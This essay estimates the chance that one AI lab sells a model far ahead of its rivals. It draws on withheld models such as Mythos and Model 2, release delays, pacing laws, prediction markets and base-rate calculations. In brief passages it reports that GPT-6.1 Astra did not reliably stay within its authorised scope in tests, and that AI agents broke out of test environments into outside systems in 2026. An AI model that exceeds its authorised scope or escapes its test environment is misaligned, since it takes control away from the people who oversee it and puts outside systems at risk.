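Anthropic and OpenAI restricted or withheld strong models in 2026. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, then released its successor in two versions, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations.

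OpenAI has also held back models over safety concerns. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI released Astra to customers in September but kept its strongest cybersecurity tools for approved users. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

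Anthropic also has a model that it does not intend to sell. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers both Mythos 5 and this internal model, called "Model 2". Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions as part of its normal research and that Model 2 is one of them. Staff use it heavily for coding, long agentic tasks and generating data. Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though not a jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

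These cases, with three others, give a rough idea of how long labs hold models back.

| Model | First known use or planned release | General release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | In-house by May 2022 | By March 2023 | About 10 months |
| GPT-4 | In-house about September 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
| Mythos Preview | With partners from April 2026 | June 2026, through its successor Fable 5 | 2 months |
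| Gemini 4 Carbon | Preview in October 2026 | November 2026 | A few weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026 | 17 November 2026, through its successor GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 to 7 weeks after the planned date |
| Model 2 | In-house by August 2026 | None planned | – |

The delays in 2026 look shorter than those in 2022, but they are minimums, because the labs may have used these models for months before outsiders learned of them.

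Mythos Preview gives the best idea of how far a lab's best model can be ahead of the products it sells. If it was as good as Fable 5, as the earlier estimate assumes, it was about 4 ECI points above GPT-5.4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best product, was 3.6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic's staff and partners therefore had a model about six and a half months of progress ahead of what the company sold to everyone else, roughly twice the model's lead over GPT-5.4 Pro.

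Model 2's advantage over Mythos 5 was presumably smaller than those 7.6 points. If it was 4 points, and Mythos 5 was about as good as Fable 5, then within weeks OpenAI's customers could buy something at least as good as Model 2, because GPT-6 Astra scored 4.5 points above Fable 5. As a rough estimate, then, Anthropic's best internal models in 2026 were three to six months of progress ahead of its own products, for a few months at a time.

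Holding a model back reduces a lab's lead in products only if it waits longer than its rivals do:

lead in products = lead in internal models − (leader's delay − rival's delay)

If a lab's internal models are 14 months ahead of its nearest rival's, but it waits six months to release them and the rival waits two, its products are 10 months ahead and miss the strict threshold.

A very large internal lead at Anthropic would probably not stay secret for long. The July edition of the RSP requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has already analysed in public. But Anthropic may struggle to make that judgement. Axios reported that the company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer register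 improvements.

### Pauses, pacing and law

In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and into outside systems several times, and pressure grew on the labs to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its training that summer. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside the labs and coordination on the pace of progress. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and three other companies then signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits.

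*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. According to the list, Anthropic said after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". The founders had said nothing in 2022 about needing to be first. The remark doesn't show that Anthropic wants to be a year ahead, because a company can be in first place by a month.

Amodei answered Calvin by listing decisions that were costly to Anthropic, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that they were very costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them. If so, those decisions are weaker evidence that Anthropic would hold back a leading model when nothing else required it.

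In November, just before Anthropic's share sale, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the RSP. If that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic already has a highly capable model, and the clause on significant leads would apply once the company had clear evidence that no rival was close.

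#### The delay to January

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on pacing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work first. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security projects, and was moving more than 100 others.

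News reports differ on what Anthropic postponed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* also mentions a postponed release, but specifies that the decision concerns pre-training, the first stage of turning research into a product. That fits Mathur's more detailed account. If these two accounts are right, Anthropic can keep selling its existing models, and customers will notice the delay only when the next generation arrives later than planned.

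Anthropic's six-week delay equals about 1.6 ECI points of progress at the current pace. Fable 5.2 was roughly two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so if Anthropic's rivals don't slow down, the delay could erase most of a lead that size. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic may also extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

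Investors did not obviously object to the six-week delay. HuffPost Greece cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's shares were up 8 percent, at $99. Other news could explain the rise, and six weeks is a short time for shareholders to wait. A year without a new model would be far harder for Anthropic because of its computing bills.

Some of the new security measures might eventually lengthen a lab's lead by slowing the leak of its methods to rivals. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

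#### What the law can stop

Rules in the United States and the European Union give a lab some reason to keep its best model internal, because they apply mainly to released models. Governments can also act quickly against a model already on sale, as the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. A product a year ahead of everything else would attract at least as much attention from governments.

Amodei's proposals would go further. He wants a law that requires companies to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and that lets regulators block training, internal use or sale if the risks are unacceptable. He also wants limits on recursive self-improvement and measures to control the pace of development.

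A law that required a lab to get permission before using a model, even internally, would reduce the advantage of hiding it. If the law also limited recursive self-improvement, it would restrict the method most likely to produce a year's lead. But a law that covered only releases would still let a lab build a lead in private.

These are proposals, and Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed. Calvin criticised a leaked draft bill that the company had shared with Congress, saying it would have overridden important parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the federal government to block an AI system. thezvi thought the bill was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it would be better than no new law.

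### What would happen to a large lead

No existing law or company policy forbids a lab from selling a model that is a year ahead of its rivals' models. A regulator might block such a model, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could delay one for as long as Anthropic's lead remained significant. That policy doesn't bind OpenAI, which held most of the largest leads between 2023 and mid-2026. OpenAI delayed its strongest models in late 2026 by weeks. If only the leader slows down, its lead shrinks by about as long as it waits.

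A slowdown that binds every lab would instead extend the leader's tenure. If all of them stopped releasing new models for a year, the company ahead at the start would stay ahead throughout. It would pass the tenure test even with a one-point lead, as long as its model was also the best in software, science and office work, though few people would say it had broken away. A six-week delay for every lab would add only about six weeks to the leader's tenure.

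Restrictions on particular uses would reduce a lab's lead in released products much less than a long delay would. Suppose a model were 14 ECI points ahead of its best rival, but its safeguards sent 8 percent of tasks, the share measured for Fable 5, to an older model that was level with that rival. If the score behaved like a simple average, the product would be 12.9 points, or 11 months, ahead, just below the strict threshold. The model would need a lead of a little over 15 points for the product to reach that threshold. The lead would shrink more in the fields that the safeguards target, so a model that refused most work in biology and computer security might fail the breadth test.

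Blocking dangerous requests works when the danger lies in a few subjects. A lab can refuse requests about viruses or software attacks and still sell a model that is far better than its rivals' at everything else. Blocking works much less well for a model that can do the work of the lab's own researchers, which is also the kind of model most likely to put one lab a year ahead. Customers would be paying for the same general ability in planning, coding and running experiments that lets the model do research, so a lab worried about spreading that ability would have to limit the whole model to vetted customers or keep it in-house.

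## Published forecasts and a worked estimate

No published forecast appears to give a probability that one lab will sell a model six or twelve months ahead of everyone else's. The closest forecasts cover which company will be in first place, or whether one company can lead for a few weeks. Estimating the probability of a longer lead requires using the record of past leads, or making assumptions about what would make a lead longer.

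### Forecasts about who leads

The most detailed forecast is FutureSearch's *By what date will OpenAI release a model that is widely regarded...*, which estimates when OpenAI will release a "step change" model. FutureSearch defines this as one that leads on more than half of the major benchmarks for at least four weeks after its release. It gives a 25% chance of a release by 15 June 2027, a 50% chance by 31 March 2028 and a 75% chance by the end of 2030.

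An AI forecasting tool probably wrote the FutureSearch forecast, since it has no named author and the site charges users to run questions. The forecast is undated, but it discusses Claude Fable 5.2 and describes GPT-6.2 as a rumour, which places it between 9 and 17 November 2026. FutureSearch doesn't list the major benchmarks, and it concedes that "widely regarded" is a matter of opinion.

FutureSearch's *Will OpenAI release a widely-recognized 'step change' model* gives a 28% chance that OpenAI will release one before its stock-market listing, which will probably be in 2027. FutureSearch considers even a four-week lead difficult, because the big labs release models every two to six weeks and keep stronger ones in reserve. GPT-6 Astra led OpenAI's own tables at its launch in September, but within 19 days it trailed Claude Opus 5.5 on most independent evaluations.

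A year-by-year version of the same forecast gives a 9% chance of success by the end of 2026 and 46% by the end of 2027, then 62%, 69% and 75% by the end of the three following years. If OpenAI hasn't succeeded by the start of 2027, FutureSearch therefore gives it about a 41% chance of doing so that year. The equivalent figure is 30% for 2028 and just under 20% for both 2029 and 2030. People who expect automated research to let one lab pull far ahead would expect the yearly chance to rise.

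The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. That estimate is sometimes useful here, but it doesn't measure one company's lead over another. The group's figure for individual companies comes from *AI 2027*, where the fictional leader's competitors start three to nine months behind. That gap is an assumption that sets up the story, and the group attaches no probability to it.

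Prediction markets mostly concern first place by any margin:

- Kalshi and Polymarket run monthly markets on which company tops the Arena leaderboard. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* reports that Anthropic won in February and March 2026, the first time it had won twice in a row. Its odds for April rose from 54% to 93.5% by mid-month, after it released Claude Opus 4.7.
- A Polymarket contract described in Struct's *Will OpenAI have a #1 AI model by June 30?* paid out if OpenAI held first place on Arena for any length of time, and a tie was enough.
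- Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a question on the size of a lead in months, Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world will the US be* (2025). It compares countries, and only 11 people had made forecasts.
- Another Metaculus question is about which company will develop the first artificial general intelligence. Among the related questions beside Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, it shows Alphabet at 33.1%, Anthropic at 26.4% and OpenAI at 21.6%. A company could be first by a week, so these odds say little about the size of its lead.

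One market on Manifold, where people bet play money, does concern the length of a lead. *Will OpenAI lose the lead in AI continually...* resolves yes if a company other than OpenAI ranks first on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for six unbroken months. It stood at 61% in October 2025, after very little trading. Anthropic or Google has led or shared the lead on the Artificial Analysis index since June 2026, so the market could resolve yes soon if ties and changes between those two companies don't matter, even though neither has been more than a few months ahead. Another Manifold market, *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position in the Chatbot Arena?*, also doesn't measure the size of a lead, since Google could hold first place by a single point.

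### A base rate from past leads

The past record gives a rough estimate for the tenure test, which requires that no rival surpass a company's model for 12 months. If year-long leads begin at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year, they follow a Poisson process, and the chance that none begins in the next t years is e^(−λt).

Nobody knows λ, so the calculation averages over many possible values, weighted by how well each fits the record. The weights also need a starting point, or prior. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which here has the same effect as adding half an event to the record. If n year-long leads began in the past T years:

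chance of at least one in the next five years = 1 − (1 + 5/T)^−(n + 0.5)

The answer depends heavily on how GPT-4 is counted in the record. The last column uses four years instead of five because a year-long lead must begin by the end of 2030 to finish within the five-year period.

| Record starts | GPT-4's lead | n | T | Chance, five years | Chance, four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Before the record starts | 0 | 2.8 | 40% | 36% |
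| March 2023 | Counts as a year | 1 | 3.75 | 72% | 66% |
| March 2023 | Falls just short | 0 | 3.75 | 35% | 30% |

Starting the record less than a year earlier raises the five-year estimate from 40% to 72%, but only if GPT-4's lead counts as a year-long one. It fell two weeks short of a year, though measurement error could account for that. If it doesn't count, the longer record contains no year-long lead and gives the lowest of the three estimates.

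Neither start date is neutral. The calculation counts only the years after its start date, as *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out about a similar method. Starting in February 2024 excludes the one long lead, because the period begins on the day that lead ended. Starting in March 2023 begins the period with that lead. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) advise against counting an event if the forecaster chose the period to begin with it, because such a period is certain to contain the event and so provides no information about how often such events happen. Their advice applies less clearly here, because Epoch AI began with GPT-4 for lack of data on older models, not because GPT-4 led for so long.

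The prior matters almost as much as the start date. Sevilla and Erdil's rule in effect adds one event to the record, while the Jeffreys prior adds half. Their rule gives a 64% chance over five years if the record starts in February 2024, and 57% if it starts in March 2023 with GPT-4 left out. They warn that the rule overestimates when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, and that it is unsuitable when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. The record here is shorter than the five-year forecast period, and the Jeffreys estimate has a milder version of the same problem. With no events in 2.8 years, its average rate of 18% a year comes entirely from the half event in the prior. If another 2.8 years passed without a year-long lead, the estimate for the following five years would fall to 27%.

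Shorter leads provide more data. First place on the ECI passed between companies nine times from late February 2024 to June 2026, so eight runs in first place began and ended in that period. They lasted about 15 weeks on average. If a run is equally likely to end in any week, however long it has already lasted, the chance that it reaches a year is e^(−52/15), or 3.1%. About 15 runs would begin early enough to reach a year by the end of 2030, so the chance that at least one does is about 38%.

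That is close to the 36% in the table, but both estimates are probably too high. A run should become more likely to end the longer it lasts, because rivals have had more time to finish their next models. The claim also requires the model to lead in software, science and office work, and neither calculation includes that condition.

FutureSearch's question is very different from this one. By the same arithmetic, a lead that has already lasted four weeks would have about a 4% chance of lasting the full year. If OpenAI has a 75% chance of releasing a step change model by the end of 2030, the chance that it releases one and that the first one stays ahead for a year is about 3%.

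All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past, and the three views disagree about whether it will. GPT-4 had few serious rivals in 2023, whereas any leader now has at least two. More competition should lower the rate of year-long leads, while automated research might raise it. Suppose the rate is 5% a year now and would rise to 30% a year once one lab automated most of its research. If that happened at the start of 2029, the chance of a year-long lead beginning between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030 would be 50%. If it didn't happen before the end of 2030, the chance would be 18%.

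### Splitting the claim into a lead and a release

A more useful estimate separates the chance that a lab gets far ahead from the chance that it sells the model while it still is:

chance of the claim = chance that a large lead arises × chance of release while it lasts

Gan's equations suggest how to estimate the chance of a lead. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a leader passes the loose threshold if it doubles its research speed while its rivals do not, or if it halves the rate at which its advances reach them. It needs both changes to pass the strict threshold. If the two are independent:

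chance of a loose lead = 1 − (1 − chance of extra speed) × (1 − chance of secrecy)

chance of a strict lead = chance of extra speed × chance of secrecy

The inputs below illustrate what someone with each view might believe and are not measurements. "Extra speed" means that speed doubles in every field in the breadth test, early enough for a lead to qualify.

| View | Extra speed | Secrecy | General release in time | Any release, including to vetted customers |
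|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads stay short | 10% | 25% | 90% | 95% |
| One lab breaks away | 70% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| The lead stays inside | 60% | 70% | 15% | 50% |

Some people expect one lab to gain a large lead and release products well beyond the frontier, while others expect it to keep its most advanced systems for internal use. They disagree mainly about whether the lab will release those systems, not about whether it will gain a large lead.

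These inputs produce the following chances for each test. The figures in brackets count restricted releases too.

| View | Loose gap | Strict gap | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads stay short | 29% (31%) | 2% (2%) | 7% (7%) |
| One lab breaks away | 64% (81%) | 26% (33%) | 30% (37%) |
| The lead stays inside | 13% (44%) | 6% (21%) | 11% (25%) |

In Gan's equations, a leader with a steady 12-month lead also stays unsurpassed for 12 months, so the strict gap and tenure tests would have the same result. The tenure column is higher because it also includes a 5% chance, assumed on every view, that a pause binding all labs keeps a slightly better model in first place for a year.

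A sudden discovery would have the opposite effect, because it can produce a large gap that rivals soon close, as happened with OpenAI's o1. The table leaves out such discoveries, so its gap figures may be too low.

Counting restricted releases makes little difference to the chance of a strict lead if leads stay short, but it more than triples that chance if the best model stays inside the company. The true increase would be smaller, because a fair comparison would also count rivals' restricted models, which would often be better than the ones they sell to everyone.

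The inputs also affect one another. A lab that automates its research may need fewer people who know its methods, so extra speed and secrecy could occur together. If the two overlapped as much as possible on the breakaway view, the chance of a strict lead on general sale would rise from 26% to about 38%, while the chance of a loose lead would fall from 64% to about 53%. Selling the model would have the opposite effect, because rivals could learn from its answers and undo some of the secrecy.

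### Which input matters most

The baseline uses values near the middle of the three views: a 45% chance of extra speed, 50% for secrecy and 60% for general release. These give a 43.5% chance of a loose lead on general sale and a 13.5% chance of a strict one. To compare the inputs, the table changes one at a time, from its lowest value in the three views to its highest, and keeps the others at the baseline.

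| Input | Values tried | Loose gap | Strict gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra speed | 10% to 70% | 33% to 51% | 3% to 21% |
| Secrecy | 25% to 70% | 35% to 50% | 7% to 19% |
| General release | 15% to 90% | 11% to 65% | 3% to 20% |

For the loose test, release is by far the most important factor. A lab can gain a six-month lead through either speed or secrecy, so doubt about one of them has a limited effect on the estimate, but the lab can't pass the test without selling the model. For the strict test, speed and release matter about equally, because a one-year lead requires every condition to hold. Raising the threshold from six months to twelve lowers the middle estimate by 30 percentage points.

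A new law could change several inputs at once. The AI Futures Project suggests letting labs use a model for research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finishes training. Customers would then probably get each model before the lab's own researchers could use it. Suppose, on the view that the lead stays inside the lab, that the rule cut the chance of extra speed from 60% to 20% but raised the chance of general release from 15% to 75%. The chance of a strict lead in products on general sale would rise from 6.3% to 10.5%, and the chance of a loose one from 13% to 57%. A rule meant to slow AI research could therefore make a large product lead more likely, because the lab would have less reason to keep its best model to itself.
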